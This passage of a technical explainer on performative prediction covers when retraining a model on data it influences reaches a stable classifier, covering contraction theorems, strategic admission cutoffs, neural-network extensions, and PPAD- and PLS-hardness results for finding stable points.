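If the institution caps predictions at M, the theorem applies and M becomes stable. But the average outcome at M is M + s, so the prediction is too low by s. It is stable only because the cap rules out better predictions, and raising the cap raises the stable prediction too. The existence of a stable classifier is therefore little evidence of its quality, and I'd be suspicious of one on the edge of its permitted set.

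The set must also include its boundary. Logistic regression, for example, gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If predicting p leads to an average outcome of (1 + p)/2, the only fixed point is 1, which the model can approach but never reach.

### When some applicants cannot move

The 0-1 loss is neither convex nor continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover the cutoff example. Stable cutoffs still existed there, from 0.6 to 0.7, when every applicant could add up to 0.2 to their score. But if some but not all applicants, chosen at random, cannot change their scores, no cutoff is stable.

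- If t is above 0.5, the institution rejects qualified non-movers with scores between 0.5 and t. It can lower the cutoff to t − 0.2, or to 0.5 if that is higher. Nobody who can move has a score in this stretch, so the results for movers stay the same. The qualified non-movers in it now get in, and no unqualified ones do, so the error falls.
- If t is above 0 but no higher than 0.5, everyone who has moved up to t is unqualified. A cutoff slightly above t rejects them all. At t = 0.5 it also rejects a few qualified people just above 0.5, but a small enough increase makes them fewer than the people in the pile.
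- If t is 0, nobody needs to move, and a cutoff of 0.5 has no errors.

Retraining cycles instead of converging. With p = 0.1 and steps of 0.01, the cutoff climbs from 0.50 to 0.59. On the data that results from a cutoff of 0.59, the error would be 10 percent at 0.60 and 9.9 percent at 0.50. The institution therefore returns to 0.50, and the climb repeats.

The condition that fails here is convexity of the best responses. On the data from a cutoff of about 0.595, a cutoff of 0.5 and one just above 0.595 have practically the same error, and every cutoff between them does worse. As in Nachbar's second example, the best-response map jumps over the diagonal. The distribution map isn't the problem, because raising the cutoff by a small amount δ moves the data by at most about 0.4δ in earth mover's distance.

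Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the score and passes one half somewhere in the permitted range. If some but not all people, chosen at random, never move and everyone else responds perfectly, no cutoff is even locally stable, so the institution can always gain from a small change. Retraining swings between the best cutoff for the original data and a higher one, and the higher cutoff falls as the share of non-movers grows. In their simulation of 100,000 people, the swings were substantial even when that share was close to zero.

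They conclude that the standard model of strategic behaviour is a poor basis for studying retraining. That model assumes that everyone knows the rule and either does just enough to pass or does nothing.

The result matters less if the institution tolerates small errors. With 1 percent non-movers, lowering the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.50 reduces the error only from 10 to 9.9 percent. An institution that switches only for larger gains would stay at 0.60, so that cutoff is still approximately stable. People's actual behavior is probably a stronger argument against the standard model. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated digital credit applications and rewarded people it classed as high earners. Participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to change their features in the right direction, but their responses varied widely.

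In an alternative model, called noisy response, each person responds as well as possible to a slightly wrong version of the classifier, with random errors that follow a bell curve. Some people aim too high and some too low, so they no longer pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap below it. The error on the induced data then has a slope that changes continuously with both the deployed cutoff and the cutoff being tested.

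This is enough for a locally stable point. The slope at a deployed cutoff measures how the error changes when the institution tries slightly higher cutoffs on the same data. If the slope is positive at the lowest permitted cutoff, a small increase doesn't help, so that cutoff is locally stable. If it is negative at the highest, a small decrease doesn't help, so that cutoff is locally stable. Otherwise the slope is zero at some cutoff, which their definition counts as locally stable. The argument still holds when non-movers are added. Local stability is weaker than full stability because a distant cutoff may have a lower error, and a zero slope doesn't guarantee even a local minimum.

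### One stable classifier or several

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many. Guaranteeing only one requires stronger assumptions. For example, if the influence ratio is below 1, there is only one stable classifier, and retraining converges to it.

Suppose the average outcome is 1 + 1.5θ when the prediction is θ, and predictions must lie between −10 and 10. Three predictions are stable under squared loss: −10, −2 and 10. At −2, the average outcome equals the prediction. The other two are stable only because of the limits, since the average outcome is 16 at a prediction of 10 and −14 at a prediction of −10. Nachbar notes that nearly every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has an odd number of fixed points. One exception is when the average outcome always equals the prediction, which makes every permitted prediction stable.

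When there are several stable classifiers, how much worse the institution does on the original data than the original-data optimum depends on which one it ends up with. If the original average outcome is 1, the original-data optimum is to predict 1. Predicting −2 instead adds 9 to the squared loss on the original data, and predicting 10 adds 81. Retraining from 1 moves the prediction to 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and then 10, where it stays. The only stable prediction that equals the average outcome it produces is −2, and retraining doesn't reach it unless it starts there.

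## When does retraining lead to a stable classifier?

Retraining leads to the same stable classifier from every starting point if the influence ratio ρ is below 1. This ratio combines how far the data move when the classifier changes with how far the best classifier moves when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved this for smooth and strongly convex losses. They also found examples where retraining fails because one of the conditions is missing.

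### The influence ratio

The ratio is

ρ = εβ/γ

where ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, β is the smoothness of the loss and γ is its strong convexity.

If the bank that gives every applicant the same prediction raises it from 10 to 15 percent, the default rate rises from 12 to 13 percent. Turning the old distribution of outcomes into the new one requires moving 1 percent of the probability from repayment (0) to default (1), a distance of 1. The earth mover's distance is therefore 0.01, or 0.2 times the change in the prediction. This ratio is the same for any two predictions, so the sensitivity ε is 0.2, which here is the absolute value of the feedback strength b.

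Suppose the earth mover's distance between two distributions is w, and a function changes by at most L for each unit its input moves. Then the function's averages over the two distributions differ by at most Lw. The proof below relies on this bound.

Smoothness and strong convexity both concern the gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ), which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. A loss is β-jointly smooth if

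‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖

so the slopes change gradually with the case and with the parameters. It is γ-strongly convex if

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

A convex loss never drops below its tangents. A strongly convex loss also rises above each tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ, so it is not flat around its minimum. The squared error (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y) in θ, so β and γ are both 2 and ρ equals ε.

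Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the risk by at most εβ. Because the risk has a curvature of at least γ, this moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ.

The bank can often work out β and γ because it chooses its loss. But it doesn't choose ε, the population's sensitivity, and *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* concedes that there is no clear way to verify it.

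### The contraction theorem

Under these assumptions, any two classifiers θ and θ′ satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖

where G(θ) is the best classifier for the data that θ produces. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable classifier, and after t rounds of retraining

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

Let a = G(θ) and a′ = G(θ′) be the two retrained models, and let d = a − a′. Let S be the slope of the risk on D(θ) at a′, in the direction of d. The proof of the first inequality bounds S from above and below.

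The upper bound comes from strong convexity, which gives

DPR(θ, a) ≥ DPR(θ, a′) + S + (γ/2)‖d‖².

Since a has the lowest risk on D(θ), strong convexity also gives

DPR(θ, a′) ≥ DPR(θ, a) + (γ/2)‖d‖².

Adding the two lines gives S ≤ −γ‖d‖². This means that if the best model for D(θ) is far from a′, the risk must fall steeply between a′ and that model.

The lower bound comes from the other dataset. On D(θ′), a′ is already the best model, so the slope in the direction of d is at least zero. Switching from D(θ′) to D(θ) moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. For a single case, the slope in the direction of d changes by at most β‖d‖ per unit of movement. By the property of the earth mover's distance, the average slope therefore falls by at most the product of these two numbers:

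S ≥ −εβ‖d‖‖θ − θ′‖.

Together the bounds give γ‖d‖² ≤ εβ‖d‖‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ‖d‖ gives the theorem.

The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If the first round of retraining moves the model by a distance s, the next moves it by at most ρs, the one after that by at most ρ²s, and so on. These distances add up to at most s/(1 − ρ), so the models approach a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged. There can't be two stable classifiers, because retraining would leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible. Unlike Kakutani's theorem, this argument doesn't require bounded parameters.

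It also shows how far the starting model can be from the stable one. In the coin example with b = 0.2, the first retraining moves θ from 0.20 to 0.24, so the stable classifier is at most 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 from the starting point. The stable classifier is at θ = 0.25, exactly 0.05 away.

Retraining needs at most 7 rounds to reduce the distance to the stable classifier to 1 percent of its initial value if ρ = 0.5, and at most 90 rounds if ρ = 0.95. For a bank that has to wait a year each round to see how its loans turn out, 90 rounds would take 90 years, so the second guarantee is of little use.

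Retraining can converge even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because ε measures every movement of the data, including movements that don't affect the best fit. In the earlier example from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, predictions change only the spread of the outcomes and not their average. ε can then be as large as we like, and retraining still reaches the stable prediction in one round.

### How retraining fails

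Perdomo and colleagues use a linear loss to show that retraining can fail to converge without strong convexity. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is βyθ, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. The risk of another model φ on these data is εβθφ, which is lowest at φ = −1 when θ is positive and at φ = 1 when θ is negative. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever, unless it starts at 0, the only stable point. This happens for any ε > 0, however small, because the risk is linear in φ and so has its minimum at 1 or −1 whenever its slope isn't zero.

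Retraining can fail to converge when the loss is convex but not strongly convex, whereas in ordinary supervised learning such a loss usually just slows training. One remedy is to add a penalty on large parameters, (γ/2)φ². The best response to θ is then −ρθ, where ρ = εβ/γ, as long as this is within the parameter limits. With ρ = 0.5, retraining from 1 gives −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on towards 0.

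Logistic regression needs such a penalty too. In their credit simulation, Perdomo and colleagues use one with γ of about 0.054, while β is at least 2, so the theorem applies only if ε is below about 0.027. Retraining can still converge at much larger values of ε, as it did at ε = 25 when *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* adapted the simulation.

Strong convexity doesn't guarantee that retraining converges if the loss has a kink. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where the outcome is again y = εθ for the deployed θ. When C is very large, the best response to an outcome y is the θ closest to 1 that satisfies yθ ≤ −1. Starting from θ = 2, the outcome is 2ε and the best response is −1/(2ε). Deploying that θ changes the outcome to −1/2, and the best response is 2 again. With ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

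Retraining can also fail to converge when ρ is 1 or more. With squared error and an average outcome of 1 + bθ, each round multiplies the distance from the stable prediction by |b|. If b = 1.5, retraining moves further from the stable prediction of −2 each round, as in the previous section. If b = −1, the stable prediction is 1/2, but retraining from 0 alternates between 1 and 0. If b = −1.5, the swings get wider each round. A different algorithm might still find the stable point, although finding it is computationally hard for some problems with ρ above 1.

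### Gradient steps and limited samples

Instead of refitting the model fully in each round, repeated gradient descent takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η × (average of ∇ℓ(z; θ_t) over D(θ_t))

where η is the step size. If a step leaves the permitted set, the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted point. It stops moving at a stable classifier, because the gradient measures only how to improve on the present data and ignores how the data would respond.

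Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence for step sizes up to 2/(β + γ) if

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

For squared error and very small steps, this means ε must be below about 1/2, whereas full retraining allows any ε below 1. They left open whether gradient descent needs the stricter condition. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove that it doesn't and that, with a suitable step size, it converges whenever ρ is below 1. However, the guaranteed progress per round is much smaller. For squared error with ρ = 0.5, their bound guarantees only that each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.95, compared with 0.5 for full retraining.

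Stochastic gradient methods use individual cases instead of the whole distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two schedules. Greedy deployment updates the model after each case and deploys it immediately, while lazy deployment makes many updates before deploying the result. Both converge to the stable classifier if ρ is below 1, the gradients' variance is suitably bounded and the step sizes shrink over time. Lazy deployment must also collect more cases between deployments over time. For smooth losses that aren't convex, the guarantee is only that training reaches a model whose average gradient on its own data is close to zero. A model with very different parameters may still have a lower loss on that data.

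Full retraining on samples also has a guarantee, but under stricter conditions. Perdomo and colleagues require that extreme cases be rare and that ρ be below 1/2, because sampling error can add as much to the apparent shift in the data as the real response does. Retraining then gets within a distance r of the stable classifier, and stays there with high probability, if the number of cases used in each round grows roughly as 1/(εr)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome.

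The credit data have ten features, so halving r multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. A lender would probably need far less data than this, because the proof requires the sample to resemble the whole distribution in earth mover's distance, but training only needs the average gradient to be about right.

### Neural networks

The contraction theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the weights. But the loss is usually convex in the prediction. For example, the squared error (f − y)² is a parabola in f, no matter how complicated the network that computes f is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore measures the distance between two models by their predictions. Here ‖f − f′‖² denotes the average squared difference between the predictions of f and f′ on the original data.

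They also replace the earth mover's distance with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) = ∫ (p′(z) − p(z))²/p(z) dz

where p and p′ are the densities of the data that f and f′ produce. Their theorem assumes that

- this divergence is at most σ‖f − f′‖² for some constant σ (the paper writes ε),
- the loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction, and its slope in the prediction is never larger than M,
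- ‖f − f′‖² is at most C times the same average on the data that any permitted model produces, and
- any weighted average of two permitted prediction functions is also permitted.

The third condition holds if every kind of case keeps at least 1/C of its original density after deployment. Under these assumptions, retraining converges to a unique stable prediction function if √(Cσ)·M/γ, which replaces ρ, is below 1.

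A network of fixed size doesn't meet the last condition, because the average of two such networks may need a larger network. Mofakhami and colleagues therefore prove a second version for squared error. It assumes that the network can approximate the best possible predictions on every induced dataset with an error of at most κ, and that deployment doesn't make any kind of case too much more common. If 2√(Cσ)·M/γ is below 1, retraining ends up near the stable function, at a distance proportional to κ. Larger networks can make κ smaller. The theorem still assumes that each round of training finds the lowest possible risk, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee.

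The earth mover's distance had to be replaced because retraining can alternate forever even when the sensitivity to predictions, measured in that distance, is tiny. In the counterexample, slopes range from 1 to 3, and a model with slope s produces data on which a model with slope s′ predicts s·s′. The loss is lowest at a prediction of 3.75, so retraining from a slope of 1.5 gives 2.5, and retraining from 2.5 gives 1.5 again.

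However, the chi-squared condition is a serious restriction. The divergence is infinite if one model produces cases that are impossible under the other, so the condition rules out the admission example, where the pile of applicants moves whenever the cutoff does.

Mofakhami and colleagues describe a response that does qualify, called resample-if-rejected. For example, a social media platform might predict the risk f(x) that a post breaks its rules, where f(x) is between 0 and 1 − δ, and reject the post with probability f(x) + δ. The user then replaces a rejected post with a new one drawn from the original distribution. For this response, σ and C are both 1/δ. With the loss (f − y)²/2, γ is 1 and M is 1 − δ, so the ratio is (1 − δ)/δ. The theorem for averaged prediction functions then requires δ above 0.5, and the one for neural networks requires δ above about 0.67.

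These platforms are unusual because, with δ = 0.7, even the safest post has a 70 percent chance of rejection, and the prediction can add at most 30 percentage points. The theorem covers neural networks, but in this example it applies only when most of the decision doesn't depend on their predictions.

### Faster rates and old data

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) removes C from the ratio by measuring differences between predictions on the induced data instead of the original data. The condition becomes √σ·M/γ < 1, with σ defined by the new measure. For resample-if-rejected, the quantity under the square root then grows as 1/δ^1.5 instead of 1/δ² as δ gets small.

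They also prove that ordinary retraining can't have a better general guarantee. For both the parameter-based and the prediction-based theorem, they construct problems in which the distance from the stable point shrinks no faster than the theorem's bound. A better guarantee therefore needs stronger assumptions or a different algorithm.

Their own algorithm trains on a weighted combination of past datasets instead of only the latest one. Weighting the last two datasets equally raises the limit on the ratio from 1 to about 1.155 if C is close to 1.

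In the linear example, training on a mix of recent datasets dampens the swings of a self-negating prediction. Suppose the average outcome is 1 − θ, so that ordinary retraining from 0 alternates between 0 and 1. If the institution instead trains on an equal mix of the last two datasets, its predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, converging to 1/2. Averaging doesn't help when the prediction is self-fulfilling and the slope b is above 1, because retraining still diverges. It can also slow convergence when ordinary retraining already converges quickly. With b = 0.2, the distance to the stable point eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.37 per round instead of 0.2.

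Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, on some problems that meet the contraction theorem's assumptions, no weighting of the datasets can shrink the distance to the stable classifier faster than by a factor of about ρ/2 per round. At ρ = 0.95, this limit would in principle still allow 90 rounds to be cut to fewer than ten. The best guarantee they have so far for an equal average of recent datasets is for the average of two.

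### Populations that respond gradually

The history-dependent response in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* takes the form

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

An equilibrium is now a stable pair (d, θ) rather than a stable classifier alone. In a stable pair, d stays the same while θ is in use, and θ has the lowest risk on d.

The paper assumes that a change in either input moves the new distribution by at most ε times that change. Retraining then converges to a unique stable pair if

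ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

For squared error the limit is 1/2, half of what it was before, because ε now measures only one round of the response. If the bank keeps the same classifier, the effects build up, and the long-run distribution has a sensitivity of up to ε/(1 − ε). Substituting this for ε in the old condition, ρ < 1, gives the new condition.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* illustrates this with outcomes and predictions that must be at least 1. If the current outcome is d and the prediction is θ, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ. With ε = 0.4, the outcome settles at (1 + 0.4θ)/0.6 for any fixed θ, and in the stable pair the outcome and prediction are both 5. With ε = 0.6, the outcome still settles for any fixed θ, at 2.5 + 1.5θ. That is always higher than θ, so no stable pair exists, and repeated retraining raises the prediction and the outcome without limit.

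If only a share q of the population reacts to the current classifier in each round, retraining can converge more slowly, but it can also converge where it would otherwise diverge. The long-run data and the stable classifier are the same as if everyone reacted at once. In the linear example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable classifier by 1 − q(1 − b). With b = 0.2 and q = 0.1, this factor is 0.92, so reducing the distance to 1 percent of its starting value takes 56 rounds instead of 3. With b = −1.5, retraining diverges if everyone reacts at once, but with q = 0.5 the factor is −0.25 and retraining converges quickly.

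The paper also considers k groups that learn about new classifiers at different speeds, with the slowest always k − 1 rounds behind. Retraining still converges if ρ is below 1, but more slowly. The institution can also wait k rounds before each retraining, so that every group has learned about the current classifier. This can reduce the number of retrainings, with a similar guarantee on the number of rounds.

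### Data that the model shapes only in part

Much of what changes a bank's data has nothing to do with its classifier. Lee and Zrnic model this by mixing two sources:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the classifier doesn't affect and α_t is its share of the data in round t. If that share is a constant α, each round of retraining reduces the distance from the current stable classifier by a factor of at least (1 − α)ρ. Retraining can therefore converge even if ρ is above 1. With ρ = 1.5, it is enough for 40 percent of the data to come from a fixed outside source, since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

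If the outside source drifts, the stable classifier drifts too, and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic add up, over all rounds, the deployed model's loss minus that of the current stable model. If (1 − α)ρ stays below 1 and the performative risk changes at a limited rate with the parameters, this total is at most proportional to the initial distance between the deployed and stable classifiers plus the total distance that the stable classifier travels. In the linear example with positive feedback, if the stable prediction rises by v each round, the deployed prediction eventually lags by v/(1 − (1 − α)b). When (1 − α)b = 0.95, this lag equals 20 rounds of drift.

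A fixed group of people who never respond therefore helps retraining converge here, because with a strongly convex loss, adding such people makes the best model change less from round to round. The 0-1 loss doesn't guarantee this, and in the admission example even a small group of people who never respond left no stable cutoff.

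## How hard is a stable classifier to find when the model's influence is strong?

When the influence ratio ρ is above 1, finding a stable classifier can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that this holds even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model.

In the hard problems, a stable classifier exists, but every known general method can take impractically long to find it. Two failures in the earlier examples have different causes. When the outcome drops from 1 to 0 as the prediction reaches 1/2, no stable prediction exists. When the average outcome is 1 − θ, the prediction 1/2 is stable, and retraining from 0 never reaches it, but other methods find it easily.

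### Nash equilibria and PPAD

In a penalty kick, the kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. The goalkeeper wants the sides to match and the kicker doesn't, so whatever they choose, one of them would rather have switched. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has one if players can randomize. His proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and gives no practical way to find the equilibrium. The existence proof for stable classifiers gives no practical way to find one either.

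Computer scientists consider a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They usually describe how hard a problem is by comparing it with other problems. For hard fixed-point problems that always have a solution, the standard comparison is the class PPAD, which they define through a puzzle about paths.

The puzzle involves a huge network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link coming in and one going out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. The solver gets the first node of one path and a short program that lists any node's neighbours, and must find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the first node has to stop somewhere. But if the nodes have 100-bit labels, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and following the path may take impractically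 long.

A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure can translate it into this puzzle. It is PPAD-hard if such procedures can translate every problem in PPAD into it, and PPAD-complete if it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, includes market equilibria and envy-free cake-cutting among the problems in this family. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, showed that finding a Nash equilibrium, to a close approximation, is PPAD-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same for stable classifiers, so a fast general method for either problem would give one for the other.

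Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems are slow to solve. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026), which classifies how hard it is to find equilibria between competing firms, still assumes for its thresholds that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Such conjectures may turn out to be false. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve. It adds that the reported results don't directly contradict the corresponding conjecture for PPAD, which already allows for speedups of that size.

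### Turning a fixed-point problem into a stable classifier

The proof for stable classifiers uses the loss

ℓ(z; θ) = ½‖θ‖² − θ·z

and a population whose data are a single point, z = g(θ). Apart from a term that doesn't depend on θ, this loss is half the squared distance between θ and z. Its slope in θ is θ − z, so the best model for the data z is θ = z. Retraining therefore replaces θ with g(θ), and θ is stable exactly when g(θ) = θ. (If g(θ) is outside the permitted set, the best model is the nearest permitted one.) Fitting the model is trivial here, so all the difficulty comes from the way the population responds.

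The loss is linear in z, so any population with average g(θ), whether it has one data point or many, leads to the same best model.

To find a fixed point of some map T, we could set g = T and look for a stable classifier. The smoothness β and the strong convexity γ are both 1 for this loss, so ρ would be the most that T can stretch the distance between two points, which may be far above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues bring ρ close to 1 by blending T with the current model:

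g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

for some λ between 0 and 1. This g has the same fixed points as T. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then g stretches them by at most 1 + λL.

Blending also shrinks the errors, because g(θ) − θ is λ times T(θ) − θ. With L = 2 and λ = 0.01, ρ is at most 1.01, but to find a point that T moves by at most 0.01, we have to find one that g moves by at most 0.0001. So there are hard problems with ρ as close to 1 as we like, if we require a sufficiently accurate answer.

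### A linear response is already hard

The response doesn't need to be complicated. Let each of the d parameters lie between 0 and 1, let the loss be ½‖θ − z‖², and let the data be z = Mθ + c for a fixed matrix M and vector c. Call θ δ-stable if its slope on its own data promises a reduction in loss of at most δ from switching to any permitted model. For a convex loss, the actual reduction is then at most δ too. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard, even when ρ is at most

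1 + δ/0.0147.

With δ = 0.001, for example, there are hard problems with ρ below 1.07.

In these problems, the institution can learn everything about the response by working out M and c from the data that d + 1 well-chosen models produce. Without limits on the parameters, it could then find the stable model by solving a system of linear equations, so strong linear feedback is tractable in that case. The limits make the problem hard because the institution doesn't know which parameters will end up at 0, which at 1 and which in between. Each pattern gives a system of linear equations, but there are 3ᵈ patterns, or about 3.5 billion for 20 parameters.

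The tolerance δ applies to the whole loss, which can grow with the number of parameters. A fixed δ is therefore stricter for larger models, and the theorem doesn't rule out fast methods that find models whose error is a small fraction of the total loss.

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness when the limits form bounded convex sets other than a box, such as a ball, even with only two parameters. That proof requires an exponentially small tolerance. With two parameters and a moderate tolerance, an institution could try every point on a fine grid.

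### What changes at ρ = 1

If ρ is at most 1, retraining doesn't increase the distance between any two models. It also leaves a stable model θ* unchanged, so the retrained model G(θ) is at least as close to θ* as θ was. The institution can therefore rule out, as a possible stable model, any model that is closer to θ than to G(θ).

If deploying a prediction θ makes the average outcome 1 − θ, then deploying 0.8 gives a best fit of 0.2, so the stable prediction must be below 0.8. Deploying 0.4 gives 0.6, so it must be above 0.4. Deploying 0.6 gives 0.4, so it must be below 0.6. Deploying 0.5 gives 0.5, so 0.5 is the stable prediction.

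With many parameters, the ellipsoid method works similarly. It keeps an ellipsoid around the remaining candidates, and at each step it tests the centre and discards part of the ellipsoid. Anagnostides and colleagues use it to find a δ-stable model in time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) whenever ρ is at most 1. This bound doesn't depend on how close ρ is to 1, so it is also a large improvement over the guarantee for retraining when ρ is just below 1. With ρ = 0.999, the contraction theorem guarantees that retraining reduces the distance to the stable classifier to 1 percent of its initial value only after about 4,600 rounds.

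Their method assumes that the institution can compute exactly the best model for each induced distribution. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the first method that works at ρ = 1 with finite samples. It averages the parameters of a suitable random mixture of models.

A simpler method, Halpern iteration, averages each retrained model with the starting model, which gets a weight of 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on. If the average outcome is 1 − θ and the starting model is θ = 0, the method produces 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429, and gradually approaches 1/2. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/δ, so it is slow if δ has to be tiny.

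Above ρ = 1, a retrained model can be further from the stable one than the old model was, so the argument for discarding candidates no longer holds. (With a single parameter, a search by halving still works at any ρ, because the direction in which retraining moves the prediction always shows a side on which a stable point lies.) For many parameters, fast methods tolerate only a slight excess over 1:

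| Influence ratio ρ | Finding a δ-stable classifier |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but slows down as ρ approaches 1 |
| Up to 1 | Time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of δ⁴ | Time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of δ | Time polynomial in 1/δ |
| Up to 1 plus a larger multiple of δ | PPAD-hard in the worst case |

The second-to-last row relies on a 2025 theorem by Jelena Diakonikolas about maps that stretch distances slightly. The multiples of δ depend on the size of the permitted set and on the loss. Since the last two rows differ only in this multiple, neither result can be improved much unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy.

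### How many times the institution must retrain

A second result doesn't depend on any conjecture. Suppose the institution can learn about the population only by deploying a model θ and seeing the best model G(θ) for the resulting data. Anagnostides and colleagues show that every method using only this information can need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if δ is a constant and ρ exceeds 1 by only a multiple of δ.

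The argument relies on a 1989 theorem by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. To find a point that a map T moves by at most δ₀, any method that can only evaluate T needs a number of steps proportional to at least

((1/δ₀ − 10)L)ᵈ⁻²

for some maps, where d is at least 3 and L is how fast T(θ) − θ can change with θ. With δ₀ = 0.05 and L = 1, this number grows tenfold with each additional parameter. Deploying a model in the blended problem reveals (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), which is exactly as informative as T(θ), so the same bound applies to retraining.

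In the linear problem, a few deployments reveal the whole response, but computing a stable classifier from it is hard. Here the response is so irregular that a few deployments reveal too little to find one, even with unlimited computing power.

### Why more regularisation doesn't settle it

An institution can always bring ρ below 1 by penalizing large parameters, because the penalty increases γ. Retraining then converges, but to a stable point of the penalized problem rather than the original one.

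In the earlier example, the average outcome is 1 + 1.5θ, ρ is 1.5, and the only stable prediction without limits is −2. Suppose the institution instead minimises ½(y − θ)² + (k/2)θ², where k sets the strength of the penalty. The best fit is then the average outcome divided by 1 + k, so ρ falls to 1.5/(1 + k). With k = 1, ρ is 0.75 and retraining converges to 2. The average outcome at 2 is 4, so the prediction is too low by 2, whereas the stable prediction of −2 matched the average outcome exactly.

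No other choice of k recovers the old answer, because the stable prediction, 1/(k − 0.5), is positive for every k large enough to bring ρ below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that added regularisation may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. If the institution wants small parameters for other reasons, the new stable point is a legitimate answer, but it doesn't solve the original problem.

### What the hardness means for an ordinary deployment

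PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method can find a stable classifier for every population with ρ somewhat above 1. This doesn't imply that a given bank's problem is hard. The proof constructs populations whose responses encode a difficult search, and nobody has shown that borrowers respond that way. A real response may be easy to handle because only a few parameters affect it or because it moves all the parameters in a simple way.

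Retraining can fail even when a stable classifier is not hard to find. At ρ = 1, for example, retraining can fail but the ellipsoid method succeeds. An institution whose models keep cycling therefore has reason to try another method before it gives up.

Farina and Perdomo make a stronger claim, that it is "provably impossible to find deterministic stable points in full generality". This is true for populations that have no stable classifier. Where one exists and the parameters are bounded, an exhaustive search can still approximate it, but the time or number of deployments required is an obstacle. Farina and Perdomo avoid both the lack of a stable classifier and the long search by letting the institution choose at random among several models.

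### Local optima in strategic classification

Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a hardness result about performative optimality rather than stability. Hardt and colleagues had shown that, in the game between Jury and Contestant, it is NP-hard to find the classifier that is most accurate after people respond. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding even a local optimum is PLS-hard. A local optimum here is a classifier that Jury cannot improve by changing its decision on any single point in the population.

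PLS is a class of local search problems. A computer can quickly check whether a small change improves a solution, but repeating such improvements until none remain may take an enormous number of steps. One of the hardest problems in the class is to divide a weighted network into two groups so that moving any single node to the other group doesn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups.

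The proof turns each node into an unqualified applicant and each link into a qualified applicant who can imitate either of its two nodes. Accepting a node's features admits one unqualified applicant but also gives the qualified applicants on its links a way to be accepted. An additional unqualified applicant for each link keeps Jury from gaining by accepting the qualified applicants directly. The weights make Jury's net gain proportional to the change in the total weight of the links between the groups, so a local optimum for Jury solves the network problem.

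A local optimum need not be stable, because Jury judges each alternative in this search by how people would respond to it, not by how well it does on the current data.

It is not yet known how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard game. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier than the general problem, because the payoffs have a special structure. They prove PPAD-hardness only for an extended game in which Jury's choice also determines Contestant's cost of changing his features, for instance through audits and penalties.

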